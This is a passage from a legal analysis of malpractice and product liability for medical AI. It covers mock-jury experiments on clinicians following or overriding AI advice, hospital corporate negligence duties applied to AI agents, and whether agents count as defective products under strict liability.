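In an American trial, a jury would decide whether the physician in the potassium case was careless, and jurors may not judge the way legal scholars predict. Verdicts on medical AI are too scarce to study, so researchers give members of the public a short fictional malpractice case, change one detail for some of them and compare the answers.

### Accepting or rejecting a drug dose

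Tobia and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in March 2020, using the chemotherapy case on which the eight-case matrix is based. A physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults a system called Oncology-AI, which recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

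Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. Of the 2,060 US adults who finished, the researchers excluded 693 for failing comprehension questions and 11 for other reasons, which left 1,356. In 2023 a largely overlapping team repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports. These are the average ratings, where a higher number means less risk of liability:

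| AI recommends | Physician | Patient receives | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Under the matrix, a physician who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI recommended. The participants considered both whether the care was standard and whether the physician followed the AI. In 2020 they thought it slightly more reasonable to follow the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose than to reject it and give the standard dose. By 2023 that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Rejecting unusual advice therefore gave the physician no clear advantage with jurors in either year. A real physician who had plainly given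 standard care, though, might win summary judgment before the case reached a jury.

The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank, from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two groups of volunteers may have differed in some other way.

The later experiment also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These physicians were more lenient overall than the US public. They rated accepting either kind of advice at about 6 and rejecting standard advice at 5.31.

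Neither experiment had a version without AI, so they can't show whether participants judge a physician less harshly for accepting AI advice or more harshly for rejecting it. In both versions where the physician rejected the advice, the AI turned out to be right, so participants may simply have judged the physician harshly for ignoring a correct answer.

### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues included the missing comparison in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the study's two cases. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist misses a chest abnormality, which delays treatment, and the patient dies.

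Of the 1,334 US adults who took part, 652 read about the brain bleed and 682 about the chest scan, which showed lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) quotes the one yes-or-no question they answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff in each:

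| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher in the first case and 13.5 points higher in the second than when no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, the share was only slightly lower than with no AI, and chance could explain the difference.

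Jurors who read that the AI had found the abnormality learned that 50 percent of the scans it flagged were normal (its false discovery rate). The other jurors learned that 1 percent of the scans it marked clear contained an abnormality (its false omission rate).

In the brain bleed case, telling jurors that the AI had a false discovery rate of 50 percent removed the penalty for disagreeing with it. A radiologist who knows that half of all flags are false alarms has good reason to doubt any one of them. It is less clear why a false omission rate of only 1 percent should help a radiologist when both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. The paper suggests that any reminder of AI's fallibility makes jurors more forgiving of human error. Jurors may also have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

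In the cancer case, the error rates changed the result by only 5.6 and 7.1 points. About 136 people read each version, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. A defence lawyer therefore can't rely on error rates to help in every case.

The 72.9 and 78.7 percent results were in the news again on 23 November 2026, when Bettelheim (2026) reported them in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Both come from the 2025 study, not a new experiment.

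### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein and colleagues published a newer experiment with the same brain bleed in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In it, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the scan, but the radiologist reports no bleed, so another doctor gives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes the bleeding worse.

For half of the 282 participants, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. For the others, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) did after a double reading. The second figure is close to the 56.3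 percent who sided with the patient in the earlier study when the radiologist had no AI.

The patient's injury was identical in both versions, so the participants were responding to how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore their reasons. The participants may have valued the extra effort, or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice but knows about the AI's flag both times. The study also didn't cover cases where the AI misses the bleed.

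### Why blame falls on the clinician

Three researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025 that people think whoever operates a technology controls it, and so assign the operator too much responsibility. Their article is an argument based on other people's research, not an experiment. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) says the research the article cites found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators.

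In McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), researchers describe two opposite mistakes physicians have to avoid, relying on AI when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right. Physicians often can't tell which they are making, because the system gives no usable reasons. One of the researchers, Shefali Patil, said doctors have to interpret flawlessly a technology that its own creators can't fully explain. The article recommends that health care organisations help with checklists for evaluating AI output, records of when the AI proved right, and practice on simulated patients.

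Perceived control is a plausible explanation, but blame based on it is not always unfair. The radiologist in Bernstein's cases saw the scan and could have reported the bleed. The case for calling the blame unfair is stronger for the physician in the potassium case, because jurors could see the physician's name on the prescription and assume the physician had more control than was true.

Whom people hold responsible also depends on how the question is worded. In *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care*, more than 80 percent of respondents held the mental health professional responsible for an error made with AI's help. But when asked who must ensure that the AI is safe, 45.8 percent chose the company that made it and only 27 percent chose the professional. A patient's lawyer who wants to hold the vendor or the hospital liable would do better to ask jurors about the system's safety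 than about who made the decision.

Jurors may also want to blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The AI's share often went to the user and the victim. If jurors in the potassium case did the same, the physician or even the patient could be blamed for the hospital's choice of settings.

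### Deciding whether to override

Every participant judged a case in which a patient had already been harmed, so these results do not show that it is safest for a radiologist to agree with the AI. Such cases exclude radiologists who correctly dismiss a false alarm. A radiologist's overall risk depends on how often an override injures someone as well as on how a jury would react.

Suppose a radiologist overrides 100 flags and two of those patients have a bleed. If both are injured and take their cases to a jury, the brain bleed results imply that the radiologist would lose about 1.5 cases on average, compared with 1.1 without AI. If a closer look at each flag reduces the missed bleeds from two to one, the expected losses fall to about 0.7. Missing one fewer bleed therefore protects the radiologist more than avoiding the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Ordering a further scan for every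 flag would also reduce the misses, but this is the defensive medicine that worries Bernstein.

The double-reading study suggests that radiologists should, when they have time, record their opinion before looking at the AI's result. The error-rate results suggest that a hospital should know how often its system is wrong for the kind of patient in question, and be able to prove that rate in court. Neither step helps much if the radiologist had no good reason to override the AI.

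The chemotherapy experiments are the closer comparison for a physician who stops an agent from renewing a prescription, because they also involve a physician rejecting a proposed treatment. They give little reason to expect that jurors would judge the physician favorably for rejecting a renewal that lacked a recent potassium test if the patient was then harmed by going without the drug. A prompt blood test and a short supply of tablets would make that harm less likely and give jurors evidence of a careful process.

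### How far mock juries resemble real ones

The participants in these experiments read a short text online and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts for each side, and then deliberate. Expert testimony could matter a great deal, since experts would explain why a radiologist might reasonably dismiss a flag. Deliberation could reduce the effect of AI if one juror pointed out that software makes mistakes, or increase it if most jurors started out against the radiologist.

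Participants also differ from jurors in how closely they follow the case. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions, and a court can't remove jurors that way. The results did hold when they included everyone. A reasonableness rating of 5 out of 7 also doesn't show how many people would have found the physician liable.

Bernstein's yes-or-no question is closer to a verdict, but it concerns only the radiologist, so a participant who wants the injured patient to be compensated has no one else to blame. The differences between versions are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, and 72.9 percent is not a reliable estimate of a patient's chance of winning at trial.

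The evidence also comes from very few cases. The experiments on physicians' liability use one chemotherapy dose, one brain bleed and one lung cancer, and the same research group ran both radiology studies. The experiments still have practical value, because lawyers negotiate settlements based on what they expect a jury to do.

All of this software only advised, which is the most serious gap in the evidence for agents. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* is the nearest evidence on software that carries out a step in care. In it, 376 people considered a patient whose consent to surgery had been taken by the surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the patient would be justified in suing the hospital. When the patient had heard about the possible complications, support for suing was low, with a median of 20 for the AI and 10 for either doctor. When the patient had not, support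 rose sharply whoever had taken the consent. Whether the patient had heard about the complications affected the ratings far more than who had taken the consent. However, the question was about suing the hospital, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would judge a supervising physician.

### An experiment for agents

A suitable experiment would keep the drug, the missing laboratory result and the injury from the potassium case, and vary the agent's level of authority. The agent would draft the renewal for sign-off in one version, act and leave a list for review in another, and act alone in a third. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of facial surgery, uses a similar range, but each participant judges several versions. Each mock juror should judge only one version, because real jurors see only one case.

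The researchers would have to separately vary the physician's power to intervene. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment on AI in legal decisions, changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the chance to intervene together, so it could not show which of them affected blame. In the potassium experiment, half of the participants at each level of authority would read that the physician had time to check renewals and could pause the agent. The rest would read that the physician had no time to check them and could not pause the agent. If perceived control explains the blame, the second group should blame the physician much less.

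That makes six versions. In a seventh, a nurse practitioner would make the same mistake, to show whether jurors judge supervising software differently from supervising a person. Participants should read a judge's instructions and testimony from both sides' experts, then give separate answers about the physician, the hospital and the vendor.

The researchers would need about 160 people per version, or 1,120 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 55 to 70 percent in the share who find against the physician, roughly the effect of a correct AI flag in Bernstein's study. A jury of six produces only one verdict, so 160 jury verdicts would take 960 people per version. It would therefore make sense to run the full experiment with individuals first and then use deliberating juries for two versions, one with sign-off and one in which the agent acts alone.

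## Judging the hospital or health system

If the physician in the potassium case never agreed to supervise the agent, the patient's best target is the hospital, which chose the agent, connected it to the records and let it renew spironolactone. She can argue that the hospital is liable for an employee's carelessness, that it was careless itself, or that it owed her a duty it could not delegate.

### Liability for employees and contractors

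Lawyers call an employer's liability for its employees *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The negligent employee can be a doctor, but also an analyst who connects laboratories to the records, a pharmacist who writes renewal rules or a manager who schedules reviews. If an analyst ignored error messages from the outside laboratory's connection, the hospital may be liable even if every clinician was careful. Cases in which an AI agent caused harm and no human was negligent will therefore be rarer than they first appear.

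A hospital can be liable for a contractor's negligence through apparent agency. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), which involved contract emergency doctors, Minnesota's highest court asked whether the hospital had held itself out as a provider of emergency care, and whether the patient had looked to the hospital rather than a particular doctor for care and relied on it to choose the staff. If courts extend that test beyond emergency rooms, it would fit prescription renewals well. The potassium patient, for example, sent her request to the health system and had no say in who or what handled it.

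But apparent agency makes a hospital liable only for a contractor's fault. If the physician competently reviewed every renewal they had agreed to review, the hospital is not liable on this basis.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Some scholars would fill this gap by analogy. In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior proposed that courts treat an AI system as an agent and the person or company that uses it as the principal, who would be liable for the harm it causes. A court could apply this to a hospital by asking whether the agent's act would have been negligent if an employee had done it. For example, if a nurse would have been negligent to renew spironolactone based on a months-old potassium result, the hospital would be liable for harm caused by an agent that did the same.

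The best argument for holding the hospital liable is that it should not be able to reduce its liability just by replacing a nurse with software. The hospital keeps the savings, so it should also pay for the errors.

The objection is that software cannot commit a tort, so a court that imagined a negligent employee in its place would be creating a new form of liability without fault, and judges may prefer to leave that to legislatures. As with the reasonable-clinician standard, the court would also have to decide how much the imagined employee knew.

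No leading case adopts the proposal, and the potassium patient probably doesn't need it. It would matter most to patients when a hospital has chosen, tested and monitored its agent carefully but the agent still makes an error that would be negligent if a nurse made it.

### *Darling* and *Thompson*

A corporate negligence claim does not require the patient to identify a careless employee. The leading case began in November 1960, when Dorrence Darling, an 18-year-old college student, broke his leg playing football. A doctor at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put the leg in a plaster cast that was too tight. Over the following days, Darling's toes swelled, darkened and lost feeling. Surgeons at another hospital eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee.

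In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the hospital. Darling, the patient, had settled with the doctor. The jury could have found that the nurses did not check Darling's circulation often enough, or that the hospital should have required a consultation with its surgical staff. The court rejected the hospital's view that it merely provided a place where doctors treated patients.

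Pennsylvania's highest court set out the duties more fully in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991). Linda Thompson, who took a blood thinner, came to the hospital after a car accident and suffered bleeding in her brain that paralysed her left side. The trial judge had granted the hospital summary judgment, but the appeal courts let her claim of corporate negligence proceed. Under *Thompson*, a hospital must:

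- maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment
- select and retain only competent physicians
- oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls
- adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies for patient care

The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the defect or procedure that created the harm, and that the hospital's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing it. She does not have to prove that anyone else was negligent. Not every state accepts all four duties, and the duty to oversee treatment is the most disputed. A hospital could argue that an agent is not a person who practises medicine, but that would help little in the potassium case, because the duties about equipment and policies cover software.

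### The duties applied to an agent

A hospital can be careless at any point from buying an agent to switching it off. This table matches each step with the closest duty in *Thompson* and gives examples of evidence that the potassium patient could look for:

| Step | Closest duty | Evidence of breach |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Equipment | Nobody asked the vendor which laboratories' results the agent could read |
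| Local validation | Equipment | The hospital relied on the vendor's tests or skipped drugs that need blood tests |
| Limits on authority | Policies | The agent could renew spironolactone on a potassium result of any age |
| Staffing of review | Oversight | Work schedules left physicians too little time to read the renewals |
| Monitoring | Oversight | Nobody compared renewals with later test results or hospital admissions |
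| Updates | Equipment | The vendor changed the model and the hospital ran no new tests |
| Withdrawal | Selection and retention | The agent kept its permissions after a similar near miss |

In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), a Wisconsin hospital had appointed an orthopaedic surgeon without properly checking his application. The state's highest court held the hospital responsible for knowing what a reasonable check would have revealed, including limits that other hospitals had placed on his practice. By analogy, a hospital that chose an AI agent without asking the vendor about earlier failures could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about them.

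Courts may expect hospitals to investigate products less thoroughly than doctors. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court doubted that hospitals should have to repeat the Food and Drug Administration's work with far less data. That concern is reasonable for an implant, which a surgeon selects and which works much the same in every hospital. But an agent's safety depends on its local connections, which the hospital understands better than any regulator. Asking which laboratories are missing from those connections also takes almost no effort.

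*Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation by the nurses' insurer NSO, suggests judging how much care a tool requires by the likelihood and nature of its errors, the chance that someone will catch them and the harm they could do. The potassium agent scores badly on the last two, because the drug can reach the patient before anyone reads the renewal and the error can stop her heart. NSO advises hospitals to negotiate for monitoring information and adequate developer insurance while the market still favors buyers. A hospital that asked for neither would find it harder to explain why it could not detect the problem.

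**Local validation.** A vendor's accuracy figure may come from hospitals whose records are better connected than the buyer's. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of a guide for academic medical centres, describes a system at Cleveland Clinic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Across more than 760,000 patient encounters, it identified 46 percent more cases than older tools and produced a tenth as many false alerts. The chapter attributes these results to local validation before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards, and warns that hospitals more often rely on vendors' figures that do not hold locally. The case for local testing is stronger for software that acts, since this system only raised alerts.

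The hospital could have run the potassium agent on a few hundred past spironolactone requests without sending anything to a pharmacy. Staff could then have asked outside laboratories for any newer results. Testing the agent only against the hospital's own records would have missed the fault, because those records have the same gap.

Hospitals grant surgeons privileges for particular procedures and can withdraw them one at a time. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose something similar for software, an "automation scope of practice" that records what a system may do and under what conditions. They classify each combination of task and action separately, so one agent could act alone on antihistamines but only draft renewals of spironolactone. A separate safety case would link that authority to evidence from the site where the agent is used.

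Liu and Liu stress that more autonomy is optional, and they want independent evaluation of whether their scheme is practical and how it affects care. A hospital is not negligent for failing to use a scheme published in November 2026. But hospitals already apply the underlying idea when they restrict what each surgeon may do, and a jury would understand why they should also restrict what an agent may do.

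**Staffing of review.** *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, another chapter of the same guide, says that "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in healthcare AI. A hospital's staffing can show whether it seriously intended physicians to review the agent's work. Suppose the agent sends 300 renewals a day and a proper check takes two minutes. The hospital needs ten hours of physicians' time each day. If it schedules one hour, physicians can check 30 renewals a day, and after nine days 2,430 are still unread. The patient could prove this shortfall from the schedule and the volume of renewals, without showing that any particular physician was lazy.

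**Monitoring.** Checking a random sample can miss a danger concentrated in one drug. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 renewals a month, including 100 for spironolactone, and overlooks a newer abnormal result in five of those 100. A random 5 percent sample of all renewals would contain about five for spironolactone and have roughly a 23 percent chance of including any of the errors. Checking all 100 spironolactone renewals would cover all five errors. In either case, reviewers would have to look for results outside the agent's own file, because the file would seem normal.

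**Updates.** A vendor can change the model, its instructions or its connections without changing the product's name. The hospital should know about these changes in advance and repeat any tests whose results they could affect. If the agent stopped searching outside laboratories after an update in March, the hospital's good results from January would be a poor defence for a renewal in April.

**Withdrawal.** After a warning sign, a hospital could stop the agent's spironolactone renewals or return them to sign-off while it investigates. It does not have to switch the agent off completely. Liu and Liu similarly suggest withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions for them fail. An earlier near miss would be strong evidence that the hospital knew of the problem, as the 2009 complaint was against Cerner in *Lowe*. The patient may have trouble getting evidence of the near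 miss, because federal law and state peer-review statutes keep many internal safety reviews out of lawsuits. Those protections do not normally cover the original medical records, so her lawyer may be able to prove the near miss from another patient's chart.

### Voluntary guidance as evidence

*Darling* also shows how non-binding guidance can affect a verdict. The jury saw hospital accreditation standards, state licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws. The Illinois Supreme Court held that these documents did not conclusively set the standard of care but helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known.

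The nearest modern equivalent is the guidance on responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, published with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and its recommendations include formal governance, risk assessment, continued quality monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The potassium patient's expert could use it to show that hospitals had been advised to keep checking AI tools after installing them. It would be less useful for establishing how old a potassium result may be, because that is a clinical question.

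The AMA's governance framework of October 2026 is more specific to agents. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the framework's basic principle is that agents performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. A hospital that could not answer these questions for its renewal agent would look careless.

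If the potassium renewal went out in June 2026, the hospital could not have followed a framework published in October. The patient could still cite the older guidance, and her expert could argue that the later framework described precautions that were already sensible.

The AMA has also published a toolkit for building such governance. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes its eight steps, which begin with making executives accountable and include evaluating vendors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, the toolkit also calls for defining permitted and prohibited uses and training staff. Patients can use such rules as evidence against a hospital that adopts them, as the bylaws in *Darling* show. Having no rules is not safer, because under *Thompson* a hospital can be negligent for lacking an adequate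 policy.

Medical associations' broader positions would carry less weight. The AMA has adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the Texas association opposes AI as an independent prescribing tool. A patient could cite both positions against a hospital that let an agent act alone. The hospital would answer that these positions are political, come from organisations whose members' work the software might replace, and do not describe what competent hospitals do.

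It is also unclear whether a patient can use governance guidance to prove a breach. Under the American Law Institute's rule, she cannot prove one with a clinical guideline, and a hospital could ask a court to treat governance guidance the same way. *Darling* supports letting the jury see the guidance, but the patient would normally still need an expert to say that a reasonable hospital would have followed it.

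### A duty the hospital cannot delegate

A non-delegable duty makes an organisation responsible for the care it arranges, even when it has carefully chosen an independent contractor to provide that care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court recognised such a duty towards a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by contractors. Lord Sumption limited the duty to claimants who are vulnerable or dependent, are in the defendant's care and cannot control how the defendant provides that care. The defendant must also have delegated an essential part of the care to someone who then performed it negligently. Hospital patients are an obvious example of such claimants.

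An English claim could be simpler than an American one, because an NHS trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Clyde & Co note that the trust could try to recover its losses from the developer under the contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The patient would not have to wait for that dispute to end.

But the duty does not clearly cover an error that no human made carelessly. Lord Sumption's last condition requires negligence by the person to whom the defendant delegated the task. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says that a trust keeps its duty when it uses AI. This could mean that the trust must ensure competent care whether a person or an AI provides it, or only that the trust is liable for careless developers and staff. The narrower reading fits *Woodland* better, and it would leave English patients with the same gap that vicarious liability leaves in the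 United States.

American courts apply the idea of a non-delegable duty less consistently. In *Jackson v. Power* (1987), Alaska's highest court held that a hospital could not delegate its duty to provide competent emergency doctors, but the legislature later let hospitals avoid that liability if they gave patients notice and the doctors were insured. For most hospitals, liability for contractors depends instead on apparent agency. *Thompson* calls a hospital's duties under corporate negligence non-delegable, which has a narrower effect. A Pennsylvania hospital may hire the vendor to monitor the agent, but it remains responsible if the vendor monitors it inadequately.

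### The hospital's defences in the potassium case

The patient's strongest claim is that the hospital let the agent renew spironolactone without access to outside laboratory results and without requiring a recent potassium test. She does not need to show that the hospital knew about her abnormal result. Hospital staff configured the connection to laboratories, so they knew or could easily have learned which ones it left out, and the need to check potassium in patients on this drug is well known.

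The hospital will probably reply that other hospitals use similar agents with similar gaps. This defence could work where custom sets the standard, since the *Johnson* court compared a hospital's checks with those of an average hospital. But as long as hospitals have hardly any custom for using agents, the patient can compare the agent with the hospital's older renewal process. If the hospital's nurses had to hold spironolactone requests until a new potassium result arrived, the hospital would need to explain why it dropped that rule for the agent.

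The hospital may also point to the list it sent the physician. The list shows that the hospital planned some review, but the review log would show whether physicians had been reading such lists. If renewals routinely sat unread for a week, the hospital's managers could have seen this in their own system before the patient requested her renewal.

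## Judging the developer under product liability

A hospital facing the potassium claim will probably say that the vendor sold it an unsafe agent, and the patient can make the same complaint against the vendor directly. She could sue for ordinary negligence, as Ruby Lowe sued Cerner, but under strict product liability she wouldn't have to prove carelessness. For that claim, she must show that the agent is a product and that it was defective. The claim must also survive preemption, the displacement of state-law claims by federal law.

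### Whether software is a product

Courts developed strict liability for things like cars, chairs and water heaters. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability defines a product as "tangible personal property" distributed commercially. It also includes items such as electricity when people distribute and use them much like tangible property.

Courts have mostly declined to treat ideas and information as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that strict liability did not cover the book's contents. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it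 was designed for.

Vendors can also argue that hosted software is a service. The hospital pays for access, the model runs on the vendor's computers, and the hospital never takes possession of anything. Courts normally judge services by negligence.

#### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

The best-known ruling on whether AI is a product, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), concerns a companion chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

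Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but she held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it. Garcia objected to some of the characters' messages and also to design choices, such as the app's failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Conway drew on an earlier Florida ruling that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

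The decision is a weak precedent. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. No appeals court has reviewed Conway's reasoning. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, had already warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

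Suits against OpenAI may produce the next ruling. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated a group of them in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the order is procedural and, despite its title, does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. No court appears to have decided that question in the OpenAI cases. OpenAI has argued in a Florida federal court that ChatGPT is not a product, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google has argued that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's in *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

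In one of the suits against OpenAI, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Under Conway's distinction, he would have to connect his injury to the product's design, because a complaint about bad advice alone looks like a complaint about information.

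#### Applying the rulings to an agent

Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes for companies defending these suits, finds three approaches in recent decisions. Some courts ask whether each allegedly defective function, such as parental controls, resembles something tangible. Others ask whether the whole app resembles a product because a company designed it, marketed it widely and profited from it. A third group separates design from content, as Conway did.

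The potassium patient has a good argument under all three. The agent itself sent an order to a pharmacy without making a check it should have made, rather than giving advice for a person to act on. This failure is closer to a pump that runs when it should stop than to a book that gives bad advice. The vendor could reply that the agent provides a service because it does a nurse's work. But a nurse treats one patient at a time, while the vendor sells the same software to many hospitals and can fix it for all of them at once.

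If a court treated the agent as a service rather than a product, the patient could still sue the developer for negligence. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. Courts are still deciding whether product liability also covers such features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### Three kinds of defect

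A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's design. Such defects are rare in software because every copy is normally the same, but a hospital could receive a corrupted installation. Suppose instead that the vendor's specification required the agent to reject potassium results older than 90 days, and the agent accepted one that was seven months old. The patient could call this a manufacturing defect, since the agent did not do what its makers intended. The vendor would answer that every copy of the model can make the same mistake, so the fault is in the design. The classification matters because the patient would not need to propose a safer design to prove a manufacturing defect.

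A design defect affects every copy of a product, and courts use two main tests for it. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test works well for a car whose brakes fail but poorly for an AI agent that renews prescriptions, because few patients know how often someone on spironolactone needs a blood test. Under the risk–utility test, a product is defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. Most states also require proof of a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

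For clinical products, a claim over inadequate warnings depends heavily on whether the law lets the maker warn the clinician instead of the patient. The Institute's restatement does not let a warning replace a reasonably available safer design, so a warning in the manual about missing laboratory results would not necessarily protect the vendor from liability.

### The hard stop as an alternative design

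For the potassium case, the obvious alternative is a hard stop. Before renewing spironolactone, the software would look for a potassium result from within a set period. If it found none, it could not send the prescription and would instead pass the request to a clinician and propose a blood test. The hospital's records held only an old result, so the stop would have worked even though the agent never received the abnormal result.

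The patient's expert would have to show that the stop's benefits exceed its costs. Suppose the agent handles 12,000 spironolactone renewals a year and the stop would hold 3,000 of them. At $50 each for a test and staff time, that costs $150,000 a year. If one in 1,000 of the held renewals would otherwise lead to a $1 million injury, the stop prevents about $3 million in losses. Some patients might run out of tablets while they wait, but even if that caused one injury of the same size, the benefits would still exceed the costs.

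The vendor would probably dispute the figures, since a shorter time limit holds more requests and prevents fewer injuries per request. It would have a harder time arguing that such a rule is impractical, because Utah officials proposed the same kind of rule for another drug, requiring a recent blood panel before Doctronic's agent renews chlorthalidone.

A fixed rule is also much easier to prove as an alternative design than a better model. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written for defendants, lists the need for a feasible alternative design as one of the principles that still limit claims over generative AI. An expert who says the vendor should have trained its model differently has to show that the new model would have handled this request correctly without making other errors more common, but an expert who proposes a hard stop can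 write a few lines of ordinary code and run them on the patient's record.

#### When the hospital switches the stop off

The vendor may have offered a hard stop that the hospital declined. New York's highest court considered a similar choice in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), in which a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The maker had offered a reversing alarm, but the bus company had not bought it. The court held that a product without an optional safety feature is not defective if the buyer knows the product well and knows the feature is available, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses, and the buyer can weigh the risk of going without it.

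A large health system could meet those conditions for most drugs, but it would struggle to meet them for spironolactone. Unless a person checks each renewal, it is hard to describe a normal use in which an agent can safely renew the drug indefinitely without a recent potassium test. A vendor that let hospitals disable the stop and also let the agent act alone would have a weaker defence than the bus maker.

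### Models that change after sale

In product liability cases, courts traditionally judge whether the product was defective when the maker sold it. That works for a bus, but a vendor may change a hosted agent every week. Courts should treat each update as a new distribution and judge the version that handled the patient's request. Otherwise a vendor could defend a dangerous update by proving that the original was safe.

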